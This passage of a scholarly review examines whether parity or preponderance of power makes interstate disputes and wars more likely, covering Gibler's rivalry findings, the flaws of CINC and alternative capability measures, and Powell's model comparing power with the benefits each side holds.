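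This result fits Gibler's account, but we would see much the same result if parity caused rivalry. Suppose a weak state begins to challenge its stronger neighbour only once it has nearly caught up. Parity would then cause the rivalry that leads to disputes, and a model that holds rivalry constant would hide most of parity's effect. Only the order of events can distinguish the two accounts. Gibler reports that rivalry comes first and leads to parity. This is plausible for many arms races, but it doesn't exclude cases in which a state becomes ambitious as it grows.

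Another estimate from the same model fits poorly with a simple version of Gibler's account. Pairs that began unequal have more disputes than pairs that began equal when rivalry and the current balance are held constant. This may be a statistical artefact. A pair's first and current balances are usually so similar that their effects are hard to separate, and in such cases the two estimates often have opposite signs.

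Gibler also tested whether the parity hypothesis holds once dissatisfaction is taken into account, as power-transition theory suggests. He measured satisfaction by how closely each state's alliances matched those of the world's leading state (Britain before 1945, the United States after). In several models, disputes between dissatisfied states were more common when one side was much stronger, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Gibler considers the effect minimal, and it disappears when he controls for rivalry. The measure is also weak, for the reasons that apply to all measures of satisfaction based on alliances.

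It is also possible that parity used to be dangerous and no longer is, but the basic model shows no sign that parity caused disputes from 1816 to 1939. The coefficient for that period is 0.066, with a standard error of 0.259, which is large enough that the estimate is also compatible with the result for the whole period.

### Counting wars and measuring risk

Gibler also looked at wars themselves. The appendix lists those from 1816 to 2001 by the stronger side's share. Since 1945, only four were between rough equals, with a share of 0.60 or less, and 33 were between less equal opponents:

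| Stronger side's share | Wars, 1816–2001 | Of these, since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 21 | 11 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 29 | 14 |

Overwhelming preponderance doesn't guarantee peace. In 27 of the 94 entries, the stronger side had an advantage of at least ten to one. These include the Italian conquest of Ethiopia, the Soviet invasion of Hungary and the American invasion of Afghanistan. The 94 entries describe 93 wars, because one war with several sides appears twice.

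The table doesn't show whether unequal pairs are more likely to fight, because it leaves out the pairs that stayed at peace. Suppose 1,000 equal pairs fight 10 wars and 9,000 unequal pairs fight 30. Three-quarters of the wars are between unequal states, but an equal pair is three times as likely to fight (10 wars per 1,000 pairs, compared with about 3.3). The four wars between equals since 1945 could reflect a low risk or a small number of equal pairs.

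In the appendix, the stronger side's share averages 0.79 across the wars and 0.86 across all pairs of states. Most wars are between unequal opponents, but the typical pair is even more unequal, so this rough comparison suggests that equality raises the risk of war.

Among pairs that share a land border, however, the average is 0.80, almost the same as for the wars. This is about what one would expect if relative power made no difference to whether neighbours fought, so it fits Gibler's argument well. But it is only a rough check. Many of the wars were between coalitions or between states without a common border, and the average for neighbours counts each pair once, however long it existed. The averages could also be similar even if the risk of war were higher at both extremes.

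### Which pairs belong in the comparison

The result therefore depends on which peaceful pairs of states researchers compare with the pairs that fought. Many researchers include only "politically relevant" pairs, usually those that share a border or include a major power. They do this to exclude states that have no realistic chance of fighting each other.

Restricting the sample to politically relevant pairs creates two problems. It leaves out some wars, such as the one between Iraq and Israel in 1948, because the two states shared no border and neither was a major power. It also keeps many pairs that were unlikely to fight anyway. By COW's definition, seven of the 193 states in 2006 were major powers, so 1,323 pairs included at least one major power. That is more than three times the number of land-border pairs in Gibler's whole dataset. Most of these pairs are extremely unequal, such as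 China paired with each small Pacific island state. The restriction may therefore still make preponderance look more peaceful than it is.

A sample of land neighbours avoids most of this problem because the pairs in it have comparable opportunities to fight. However, it leaves out naval powers and distant interventions, which account for some of the most one-sided wars. Gibler instead controls for contiguity, which is not quite equivalent. His models allow neighbours a higher overall risk, but a tenfold advantage still has to change the odds by the same proportion for neighbours as for states on opposite sides of the world.

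Repeated observations of the same pairs are a problem here, as in Bremer's study, because the balance of power within a pair hardly changes. The pairs also overlap. In 2001, the United States belonged to about 190 of them, so one change in its foreign policy could affect them all. Gibler controls for the time since a pair's last dispute, which accounts for some of the dependence between observations of the same pair but not for the dependence between pairs that share a member.

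The problem matters most for the preponderance school. In Gibler's basic model, the pacifying effect of inequality would no longer be significant if the standard error were just 4 percent larger. Corrections to the dispute records could also easily change the estimated effect, since *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* makes major changes to the dates, participants or other details of about a third of the disputes.

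The most direct solution would be to compare each pair of states with itself, at times when its members were more and less equal in power. This would control for everything about a pair that never changes, including its location and how its states were formed. But most pairs never have a dispute, and most balances of power barely change, so the result would depend on the few pairs that have disputes and whose balance shifts. These would be mostly rivals, for which it is hardest to tell whether parity or hostility came first.

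### Replies and what remains of the claim

As of July 2025, the journal's page for Gibler's article listed no published comments. Gibler's appendix adjusts for distance, which *Power, Parity, and Place* says researchers overlook, and the adjustment made little difference.

Park and Colaresi challenged Gibler's related argument that settled borders explain the peace between neighbouring democracies better than democracy does. They found that border stability did not have the same effect for states that aren't neighbours. Gibler replied in *Contiguous States, Stable Borders and the Peace between Democracies* that his argument had always been about neighbours and that it held up well among them. It seems right to judge parity by the same standard, because a theory about states that might fight doesn't need to explain the peace between states that never would.

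Power-transition writers could object that Gibler tested a broader claim than theirs. *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* predicts war between the leading contenders in a global or local hierarchy when they reach parity and the challenger's military build-up exceeds the dominant state's. A test on all pairs of states is weak evidence about this narrower claim, though Gibler's question about whether the rivalry came first also applies to the build-up.

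Gibler's evidence leaves little support for the idea that a large advantage greatly lowers the risk of a dispute for an average pair of states. It weakens the findings of Geller and Moul much less. They studied rivals or great powers already in dispute and found that their conflicts were more likely to become wars near parity. Those states had something to fight about, so the result can't be explained by pairs that don't, such as distant islands. Gibler's regressions also predict the onset of disputes, not their escalation. None of these models measures what each side holds, so they don't test Powell's claim about power and existing holdings. Large, sudden shifts in power are also so rare in the data that averages across all pairs are weak evidence about what happens after one.

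## Measures of capability and how they change the results

Nearly all the studies of pairs of states measure power with CINC, COW's average of a state's shares of world population, industry and military strength. In the studies that find that equal pairs fight more, "equal" means having similar CINC scores. If pairs with similar scores are often unequal in power, these results are weak evidence about parity.

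### What CINC rewards and what it leaves out

CINC scores depend mostly on a country's size. China's score for 1860 is 0.174, more than a sixth of the capabilities of all states. That year, a British and French force of fewer than 20,000 men captured Beijing. The index includes China's enormous population but not the age of its weapons.

CINC still favours China. In *Assessing the Power of Nations*, Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021) object that it has China overtaking the United States in 1995, which few people would accept. China scores so highly partly because it now makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone adds over 0.08 to its score. The United States accounts for more than a third of the world's military spending, but this adds only about 0.06 to its score.

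The political scientist Phil Arena similarly argued that CINC gives too much weight to raw materials and ignores the quality of armed forces, a criticism the blog Duck of Minerva discussed. China's lead on CINC might be real in the sense that the United States might be unable to conquer it in a total war, but few disputes are about conquest.

CINC also counts a soldier with a musket the same as a soldier with a machine gun. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816–2023* provides better information about weapons. It covers 29 technologies, from small arms to armed drones, and estimates each country's overall level of arms technology.

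Nuclear weapons are harder to include. Fisunoglu and colleagues cite a finding by Charles Doran that adding them to CINC as a seventh component changes the results only marginally. The change is small mostly because the index averages each state's shares of world totals. For example, two invented states, Arden and Belmar, have scores of 0.050 and 0.004. If Belmar acquires 50 of the world's 12,000 warheads and Arden has none, the seventh component reduces Arden's advantage only from 12.5 to one to about 10.7 to one, although invading Belmar has become far more dangerous.

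In the discussion on Duck of Minerva, Arena replied to critics that a nuclear threat may be believable when a state's survival is in danger but not in a smaller dispute. If so, a capability measure that omits nuclear weapons could still work for smaller disputes.

A CINC ratio also leaves out alliances, since it compares two states as if they fought alone. If a friendly state with a score of 0.060 would send half its strength to help Belmar, Arden's advantage over the two falls to about 1.5 to one. Kim and Moul included allies when they studied the great powers.

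The scores also change when states enter or leave the system. Suppose former colonies with 2,000 million people and very little industry join the world of Arden and Belmar, raising the recorded population from 8,000 to 10,000 million. Arden's score drops from 0.050 to 0.049, though nothing in Arden has changed. Its advantage over Belmar rises only from 12.5 to 12.9, because Belmar's score drops too. This flaw therefore distorts studies that follow one state's score over time more than studies that compare two states in the same year.

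The Correlates of War Project once mistakenly listed Russia as having 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting that entry, one of about 72,000, cut Russia's capability score from 0.11 to 0.05.

The figures for military spending are especially poor. Jeff Colgan, commenting on the Duck of Minerva post, pointed out that governments may exaggerate their spending in some years and hide it in others. Even honest governments differ in what they count, such as whether they include soldiers' health care. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) says that missing values and measurement error threaten existing findings, and uses a statistical model to combine many sources and fill the gaps.

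### Whether the stronger side wins

One obvious test of a power index is whether it predicts who wins. In 1983 Zeev Maoz found that, in a sample of 164 disputes, outcomes were unrelated to the two sides' capabilities. He thought that resolve, or willingness to accept losses, explained them better. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio predicted how militarized disputes ended barely better than random guessing.

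Capabilities do seem to affect who wins once a war has started. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer 2018) found that states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win their wars, whether or not they were richer or more democratic.

Bargaining theory suggests why disputes might be different. A dispute short of war usually ends when one side gives way or both lose interest. In the earlier example in which A didn't know B's cost of fighting, B gave in 62.5 percent of the time whether A had a 20 percent or an 85 percent chance of winning a war, because A demanded more when it was stronger. A researcher who recorded only which side gave way would conclude that power had no effect, even with a perfect measure of power.

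It also matters who moves first. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* (2015) uses a Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking competitors from their wins and losses. Each competitor has a strength *s*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is:

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

The study found that moving first brought little advantage in wars but a substantial one in lesser disputes. This could mean that a sudden move works, or that states start the disputes they expect to win. Either way, a capability ratio leaves out something that affects the result.

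CINC does not fully explain the ratio's poor record in disputes. Carroll and Kenkel got much better predictions from the same underlying data, so the ratio must discard a good deal of useful information.

### How the DOE score works

Carroll and Kenkel's replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, estimates the probability that each of two states would win a dispute between them, and the probability of a stalemate.

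Carroll and Kenkel trained their model on past disputes, using each state's six CINC components as separate predictors with no fixed formula for combining them. Because the data have many gaps, they used multiple imputation, which produces several complete copies of the data, each with different plausible values in the gaps. They then trained many kinds of machine-learning model on the copies and combined them into an ensemble, giving more weight to the models that best predicted disputes left out of their training. The ensemble can score any pair of states in any year, including pairs that never had a dispute.

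This approach can find patterns that an equally weighted average of six shares can't. For instance, a large army may be useful only if the state can pay for its equipment.

To compare the score with the capability ratio, they used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model had given to whatever happened. A model pays a small penalty for a confident forecast that turns out right and a very large one for a confident forecast that turns out wrong. The predictive gain is the proportional reduction in the average loss:

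gain = (*L*₀ − *L*ₘ) / *L*₀

Here *L*₀ is the loss of a forecaster who knows only how common each outcome is, and *L*ₘ is the loss of the model.

Suppose 80 percent of disputes end in stalemate and each side wins 10 percent. A forecaster who always gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.639. A model with a loss of 0.632 has a gain of about 1 percent, and one with a loss of 0.511 has a gain of 20 percent. Carroll and Kenkel describe their score as an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio, and the difference between these two invented models is roughly that large. Even a 20 percent gain leaves four-fifths of the original loss, so the better model would still leave out most of what decides a dispute.

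A large gain may also come from predicting stalemates better rather than from better identifying the stronger side. Two states that could hardly reach each other would probably stalemate whatever their relative power.

### The 18 reanalyses

Carroll and Kenkel then reran 18 published analyses of pairs of states, replacing the capability ratio, a control variable in each, with DOE scores. This usually improved the fit, both on the data used to estimate each model and on data held back from it. The improvement on the held-back data is more important, because a more complicated measure can nearly always fit the estimation data better.

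The studies listed in Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* include research on capitalism and peace, refugees as a source of conflict, the behaviour of dictators, nuclear guarantees to allies, and Park and Colaresi's challenge to Gibler on stable borders. Two others examine whether states obey the laws of war and what kind of treaty they sign over shared rivers. It is a little surprising that a score trained on dispute outcomes would be a suitable measure of power for all of these.

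A bad control for power can distort other findings. If democracies tend to be strong in ways that the capability ratio misses, the effect of their strength may appear in a model as an effect of democracy. Better fit does not show that this happened in any of the 18 studies. It also can't show whether parity is dangerous, so researchers have to examine what the new measure implies about pairs of states with equal and unequal power. Carroll and Kenkel did so for one further study, by William Reed and colleagues, and their result contradicted that study's original conclusion about power and existing benefits.

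### Learning only from disputes that happened

The DOE score is estimated from disputes, but most weak states avoid disputes with much stronger ones. Better algorithms can't remove this weakness.

Suppose 1,000 weak states each face a demand from a far stronger state. Of these, 950 would lose a dispute 95 percent of the time, so they give in at once. The other 50 have some hidden advantage, such as a secret ally, and would lose only 60 percent of the time. They refuse, and only their disputes enter the data. A model trained on these disputes predicts a 60 percent chance of defeat for all 1,000 states, when the true average is about 93 percent.

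The bias can also go the other way. If strong states start disputes only with opponents they know are unprepared, the recorded disputes will exaggerate how easily strong states usually win. Nobody can tell from the outcomes alone which kind of selection is more common.

The problem is worst for the most unequal pairs, because so few of them have had disputes. For a superpower and a remote microstate, the model has to extrapolate from cases that differ in many other ways. The model is also trained on disputes from the whole period, so a score for 1850 may reflect disputes from 1950. That is reasonable for a measure of who would have won, but less so for a measure of what the two governments expected.

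### Measures based on wealth

Other researchers have built simpler measures around GDP, each with a different view of what a state can use against an opponent.

In 2020 Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed Surplus Domestic Product (SDP), which subtracts the cost of keeping the population alive. They set this at $3 per person per day in 2011 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living:

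SDP = GDP − ($3 × 365 × population)

Michael Beckley's 2018 measure of net resources deducts more. A populous country has to feed, police and govern its people, and a poor country uses more resources to produce the same output. Beckley approximates what remains by multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

Suppose Corvia has 600 million people with an average income of $2,000, and Delland has 40 million with an average income of $25,000:

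| Measure | Corvia | Delland | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $1.2 trillion | $1.0 trillion | Corvia, 1.2 to 1 |
| Surplus Domestic Product | $0.54 trillion | $0.96 trillion | Delland, 1.8 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per person (GDP in trillions, income in thousands) | 2.4 | 25 | Delland, 10.4 to 1 |

Delland and the other country are close to parity by GDP, but by net resources Delland has the overwhelming advantage that Weede thought was necessary for peace. If they fought a war, a researcher using GDP would count it as evidence that parity is dangerous, and a researcher using net resources would count it as evidence that preponderance doesn't prevent war.

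Multiplying by income per person is a rough correction. It counts a rich person's output as more useful for war than the same output from several poor people, in exact proportion to their incomes, and there is no particular reason the proportion should be exact.

Fisunoglu and colleagues think that SDP underestimates how well poor societies can mobilize, and give the example of North Vietnam, which was much poorer than South Vietnam. They prefer GDP multiplied by an index of political capacity, which combines life expectancy with how close a government comes to collecting all the tax it could. One of the group, Jacek Kugler, co-wrote *The War Ledger*.

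The measures are judged mainly by whether the resulting rankings look right for the great powers since 1980. This check is reasonable but risky for power-transition researchers, because they have expectations about which states should be rivals. The measures also give different dates for the latest transition. China passes the United States in 1995 by CINC and around 2015 by GDP adjusted for the cost of living, but only approaches parity around 2019 by GDP weighted for political capacity. A test of whether transitions cause wars needs a date, and these dates are more than twenty years apart.

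Williams compares many of the measures in *The Balance of Power and War* and finds them strongly correlated, so he thinks the choice of measure will rarely change a study's results much. In the great-power data of Fisunoglu and colleagues, however, the correlation between GDP and SDP is 0.98, but between GDP and CINC it is 0.62. Changes from one observation to the next agree even less, with a correlation of only 0.11 between changes in CINC and changes in politically weighted GDP. A researcher comparing large states with small ones could therefore use almost any measure, but one studying shifts in power might get a different answer from each.

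### Measures based on weapons

A rich state can be badly armed. Souva (2023) argues in *Material military power* that the usual indexes describe latent power, the resources from which a state could build armed forces, and include major weapons only indirectly. His measure, which covers 1865 to 2019, directly counts large naval, air and land weapons systems, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

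The Modern War Institute's *How Do You Actually Measure Military Capability* describes a similar unfinished project, the Military Equipment Index. Its researchers complain that available estimates of firepower equate what a state owns with what its forces could do in combat. Any count of weapons can have the same flaw if it ignores training, repair and supply.

| Measure | Calculation | Purpose |
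|---|---|---|
| CINC | Average of six shares of world totals | General material strength |
| Surplus Domestic Product | GDP minus subsistence | Income available for arms |
| Net resources | GDP × GDP per person | Resources left after a country's running costs |
| Politically weighted GDP | GDP × tax performance × life expectancy | Resources a government can mobilize |
| Material Military Power | Major weapons, including nuclear weapons and missiles | Force available now |
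| DOE score | Machine-learned from past disputes | Expected outcome of a dispute |

The best measure of capability depends on how long a conflict would last. In a month-long crisis, the weapons already in service matter far more than steel output. In a five-year war or a thirty-year rivalry, a state can turn its wealth into weapons. The theories also differ in time scale, since power-transition theory is about slow growth, while a government that doubts an enemy's threat is probably thinking about the forces it would face next week.

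### The loss of strength over distance

All of these measures describe a state's power at home. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that the power a state can apply declines with distance, and called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Troops far from home need ships, fuel and bases, and protecting these takes other troops. In Boulding's account, a weak state should give in if the strong state is still stronger after losing strength over the distance between them, and fighting is more likely where the two sides' remaining strength is similar.

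In 1981 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita turned distance into days of travel for use in statistical work. He assumed that forces could cover 250 miles a day before 1919, 375 between then and 1945, and 500 afterwards. Suppose a state has ten times the power of another that is 3,500 miles away, and loses 15 percent of its remaining strength with each day of travel:

| Period | Days of travel | Power of the strong state on arrival | Power of the weak state at home |
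|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1919 | 14 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1919–1945 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| After 1945 | 7 | 3.2 | 1 |

In 1900, a state with a tenfold advantage at home would have been no stronger than its opponent at the opponent's border. If the weaker state had attacked instead, it would have faced odds of about 97 to one. The same two states in the same year can therefore be equal or extremely unequal depending on where they would fight, and a dataset with one capability ratio for each pair can't represent both cases.

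Power need not decline smoothly with distance. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* adds a fixed cost of entering a conflict to Boulding's model and tests it in an experiment. When this cost was higher, participants were more likely to end up with exclusive territories. A state that must build a fleet before it can land troops may likewise stay out of a distant region completely.

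Distance also matters less for some states than others. Fisunoglu and colleagues see little reason to adjust the scores of great powers for distance, because the United States and Russia can already reach each other with enormous force.

Adjusting for the gradient could change the evidence on parity considerably. *Power, Parity, and Place*, published online in August 2025, argues in its subtitle that forgetting the gradient "misses the relative power relationship". If capabilities aren't adjusted for distance, peace between large states and small, distant ones counts as evidence for preponderance. The adjustment makes some of these pairs equal, so their peace counts as evidence for parity instead.

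Distance also reduces a state's reasons to fight, so a model needs to control for distance as well as adjust the capability scores for it. The adjustment made little difference in Gibler's models, so ignoring distance probably doesn't explain why his estimate of parity's effect is so fragile.

### How measurement error biases the parity estimate

Random errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If *V* is the true variance of the logarithm of the capability ratio across pairs, and *E* is the variance that random errors add, then approximately:

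estimated effect = true effect × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Suppose *V* is 2 and *E* is 1, so the estimate is two-thirds of the true effect. The estimate of −0.16 for pairs of developing states would then imply a true value of −0.24. A tenfold advantage would be associated with 42 percent lower odds of a dispute, rather than the 31 percent implied by the original estimate.

Control variables make this worse. If region, distance and major-power status explain half of the true variation in relative power, *V* falls to 1 while *E* stays the same, and the estimate is only half of the true effect. Adding controls may therefore shrink the estimated effect of power even if the controls explain none of the difference in conflict. This could account for a small part of what Gibler found, but not for the near disappearance of the effect when he controlled for three rival pairs, because so few pairs explain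 very little of the variation in power.

Measurement error can also make two equal states look unequal, but it cannot make them look more equal than they are. If one state's score is 20 percent too high and the other's is 20 percent too low, one appears 1.5 times as strong as the other. Which pairs appear closest to parity in the data therefore depends partly on chance, and this makes it hard to find any special danger at exact parity.

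Other errors could exaggerate the effect. CINC counts soldiers and military spending, so it changes when rivals arm against each other, as Gibler describes. If Belmar triples both because it expects a war with Arden, the ratio of their CINC scores falls from 12.5 to 7.5, below Weede's ten-to-one threshold, while the ratio of their GDPs would hardly change.

The Soviet Union may be the most important case. Fisunoglu and colleagues argue that CINC grossly exaggerated Soviet capabilities before 1990, mainly because the country devoted so much to its armed forces, while Soviet GDP was never close to that of the United States in the years they examine. CINC therefore treats the many American–Soviet disputes as disputes between near equals. Gibler's basic result depends on three pairs of states, including this one. Under a measure based on wealth, at least some of those disputes would be evidence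 against the claim that inequality keeps the peace.

These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has good estimates of their size. Arena's rule was to put little trust in an analysis whose results would change if a key variable were off by 20 percent, and many estimates of the effect of parity are probably that fragile. Random errors of this size matter less when classifying the most unequal pairs, since a pair at 300 to one would still be far above ten to one. But the error in China's score for 1860 was systematic. An index that ignores technology will overrate every populous state with old weapons, and adding more pairs to the data will not correct this.

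## Tests that compare power with what each side already holds

Even an accurate capability index measures only what a state could bring to a fight. In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on how a state's chance of winning compares with the share of the disputed good it already has. Testing this requires measuring both, which few researchers have tried, mostly because nobody keeps a record of how much each side holds.

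### Why this test is sharper

Take two states, A and B. A's share of the power, treated here as its chance of winning a war, is either 50 or 90 percent, and so is its share of the benefits. B has the rest of each. Powell's formula gives these probabilities of war:

| | A holds 50 percent of the benefits | A holds 90 percent of the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A has 50 percent of the power | 0 | 0.24 (B may attack) |
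| A has 90 percent of the power | 0.24 (A may attack) | 0 |

Preponderance writers expect less war in the bottom row, and balance-of-power writers expect less in the top row. Neither school has reason to expect a difference between the columns. According to Powell, two pairs of states with the same nine-to-one power ratio can have very different risks of war, and only information about benefits can distinguish them.

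Other formal models reach different conclusions from Powell's. In Fearon's model, the distribution of power doesn't affect the likelihood of war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman built a bargaining model in which war is least likely when power is uneven, and dissatisfaction with the status quo doesn't affect the likelihood of war. Data on power alone can't distinguish Powell's account from one in which neither power nor benefits matter, because both rows of the table would average 0.12 if its four cells were equally common.

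The model has to include the gap between power and benefits, or let the effect of power vary with benefits. Adding benefits only as another control variable does not help. A linear model with separate terms for power and benefits would predict 0.12 for every cell, and the researcher would conclude that neither variable mattered.

### Why benefits are hard to observe

States can dispute territory, trade rules, influence over a neighbour or rank in an international body. To express what each side holds as a single share of the total, a researcher has to decide how much each of these is worth. Suppose A holds a disputed island, B holds the fishing ground around it, and the two are equally strong. If the island makes up 80 percent of the total value, A holds more than its power would win, and B has a grievance. A has the grievance instead if the fishing ground makes up 80 percent.

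Successful bargaining also makes the theory harder to test. When A becomes stronger and B quickly concedes something, the mismatch may be gone before a yearly dataset can record it. If the researcher updates A's power but misses the concession, the data will show a large mismatch and no fighting. This looks like evidence against the theory, even though both states acted as it predicts.

A gap between two quantities is also harder to measure than either one. Strong states usually hold more, so power and benefits rise together, and the difference between them varies much less than they do. For example, let each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the other. The variance of the difference is then:

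1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

Suppose power and what each side already holds both have a true variance of 1, the gap between them has a true variance of 0.4, and random measurement error adds 0.3 to the variance of each measure. A study of power alone would recover about 77 percent of its true effect (1/1.3). A study of the gap would recover only 40 percent (0.4/(0.4 + 0.6)), because the errors in both measures add up. A weak result for the gap is therefore much less damaging to a theory about the gap than an equally weak result for power would be to a theory about power.

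### What similar foreign policies can show

Many researchers lack a direct record of benefits, so they use the similarity of two states' foreign policies instead. They compare the states' alliances, as power-transition researchers do, or their votes in the United Nations.

The main problem with this measure is that A's votes resemble B's exactly as much as B's resemble A's, so the score can't show which state holds less than its power would win. A strong state with a small share and a strong state with a large one could have the same score, yet Powell's model makes opposite predictions for the two cases.

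Comparing each state with the world's leading power gives each its own score, but that score doesn't measure how a state views a particular dispute. Greece and Turkey are both allies of the United States, yet they have argued over the Aegean for decades. We can infer little from their shared ally about how either views the division of that sea.

Powell and Gibler also mean different things by "dissatisfied". In Powell's sense, at most one state in a pair can be dissatisfied, because two states that agree about the odds can't both expect to gain by fighting over the same good. Gibler's test of power-transition theory included pairs in which both states were dissatisfied, which makes sense if their grievance is against the international order. He found extra disputes among very unequal pairs of this kind. That result looks a little like the bottom left cell of the table, but it is weak support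 because his measure can't show whether the stronger state was the one that held too little relative to its power.

Dory (2020), in *Satisfaction and State (Mis)behavior*, found that satisfaction mattered to whether states started conflicts and to how they settled certain types of conflict. He also found that dissatisfied states promote new international organizations under some conditions. A state that wants a larger share may therefore try to build an institution that gives it one, so even a perfect measure of dissatisfaction would not predict war very well.

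Data on foreign-policy similarity can support the claim that states with conflicting aims fight more. The more specific claim, that a state is dangerous when its power exceeds its holdings, also requires data on what each state holds.

### The 2008 study and its reanalysis

In 2008 William Reed, whose earlier work linked parity to uncertainty, and his co-authors Clark, Nordstrom and Hwang published a test that related conflict to both power and benefits. Under the bargaining model, conflict should be most likely when one state is far stronger than the other but has the smaller share of the benefits. Reed and his colleagues did not conclude that this always holds.

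Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with their DOE scores, which estimate how a dispute between two states would end. They found that the probability of conflict was always highest when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power.

In Powell's formula, if A holds 30 percent of the benefits, the risk of war is zero when A also has 30 percent of the power. The risk rises to 0.25, the highest value the formula allows, when A has 95 percent of the power. It also rises if A becomes very weak, because B's share of the power then exceeds its share of the benefits, but it reaches only 0.19 when A has 5 percent of the power.

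A better measure of power could plausibly reverse the conclusion. CINC rates some pairs as equal even though one side would almost certainly win a war. If that side held only half the benefits, the pair would belong in the bottom left cell of the table, but CINC would put it in the top left. The pair's conflicts would then make parity look dangerous even when benefits were evenly shared, and would be missing from the cell where the theory predicts them.

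DOE scores are also closer to Powell's *p*, the chance of winning, than a ratio of steel, soldiers and people, which is only a rough guide to it. But the scores include stalemates, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose A holds half the benefits and has a 15 percent chance of winning a dispute, a 5 percent chance of losing and an 80 percent chance of stalemate. If the researcher ignores stalemates, A's chance of winning is 75 percent, and the gap between power and benefits is 0.25. If a stalemate leaves each side with what it had, A can expect to end up with 55 percent of the benefits (0.15 + 0.80 × 0.5), and the gap is only 0.05. Powell's formula gives a probability of war of about 0.19 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

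Another reason for caution is that the scores may not measure power alone. Carroll and Kenkel trained their model on disputes that happened, and the state that held the disputed good may have fought harder to keep it. If so, the scores also reflect some information about benefits, and the test's measures of power and benefits may not be fully separate. This isn't straightforwardly circular, since the scores come from how disputes ended and the test is about whether conflict occurred.

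A ranking also doesn't show how much the risk of war differs between conditions. In Powell's model, a state that holds 10 percent of the benefits goes to war with probability 0.24 at parity and 0.25 when it has 90 percent of the power, so preponderance would rank as the most dangerous condition by a trivial margin. In the one-period model of Herrera and colleagues, where the division of benefits can't adjust, the corresponding probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8.

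The reanalysis fits poorly with power-transition theory, which predicts that a dissatisfied state is most dangerous near parity. The theory barely addresses states that are both dominant and dissatisfied, because it assumes the dominant state arranged the international order to suit itself. In an ordinary pair of states, there is no reason to assume the stronger one had that opportunity.

### Who holds the contested territory

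Territory avoids several of these problems. An outsider can usually see which state controls a piece of land before any fighting starts. Bell (2017), in *Power, territory, and interstate conflict*, used territorial claims in this way. He argues that when the weaker of two states controls contested territory, conflict becomes more likely to begin as the stronger state gains power.

The claimant in this case is already the stronger side, so any growth in its power makes the pair more unequal. The usual models of disputes would predict a lower risk as the capability ratio rises, but Bell finds a higher risk. This situation is common, and a government that relied on the average effect of inequality would misjudge the risk.

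In the bargaining model, a claimant's power is its chance of winning a war. If it holds none of the contested land, the gap between its power and its holdings equals that chance. Powell's formula puts the risk of war at 0.09 when the chance of winning is 10 percent, 0.21 at 30 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent.

Beyond that point, the risk in Powell's formula stays flat, which fits Bell's result badly because Bell's claimants are already stronger than their opponents. In Herrera and colleagues' one-period model, which has no bargaining, the risk keeps rising as the claimant's chance of winning rises. That model would be the better description if governments find land especially hard to give up peacefully, as they may. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the flat stretch in Powell's formula comes from the range of costs he assumed.

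Bell's design depends on which claims exist, and states choose when to make them. Sakuwa and Thompson's *Regional Power Ascent and Territorial Disputes* examines the conditions under which states, especially those rising to primacy in their region, open new territorial claims. If rising states do make more claims, a study that takes existing claims as given will miss part of the effect of growth. Suppose 100 pairs of states have 10 claims between them, each with a 4 percent risk of conflict. After one side of each pair grows, they have 15 claims, each with a 6 percent risk. The risk per claim has risen by half, but the expected number of conflicts has more than doubled, from 0.4 to 0.9.

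The opposite error is also possible. A government that has already decided to expand may build up its army and announce a claim as part of the same plan. Its growing power and the later conflict would then both result from that decision. Gibler similarly argues that rivalry leads states to arm.

Bell also draws implications for managing conflicts. Giving land to a dissatisfied state to correct a mismatch between its power and its holdings can widen the mismatch, because land can be a source of power. If a border runs along a river, a foothold on the far bank might greatly improve the claimant's chances in a later war. Suppose the claimant has a 60 percent chance of winning and holds half the territory. A concession that raises its holdings to 60 percent but its chance of winning to 75 percent widens the gap from 10 to 15 percentage points.

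### Groups within a state

Researchers can also look for this pattern in civil conflict, because an ethnic group's political power is often easier to observe than a country's share of international benefits. Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, compared the political power of ethnic groups with their military power. They used machine learning to estimate military power from the groups' characteristics and the outcomes of civil conflicts in Africa and the Middle East. They found that the imbalance between the two was crucial to understanding how likely a group was to take part in a conflict.

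This is useful support because it comes from different actors and different data. It isn't fully independent, as Morelli also helped develop the theory of political and military power that the study tests. The military measure has the same weakness as the DOE score, since it is based only on groups that fought. The result transfers imperfectly to states, because a government can shut a group out of office by decree, while few states have that much control over what another state holds.

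### What mismatch does to the parity question

If the risk of war depends on the gap between each side's power and what it already holds, parity has no fixed effect for a statistical study to find. The estimated effect will depend on how often power and holdings match among the equal pairs of states in the sample and among the unequal pairs.

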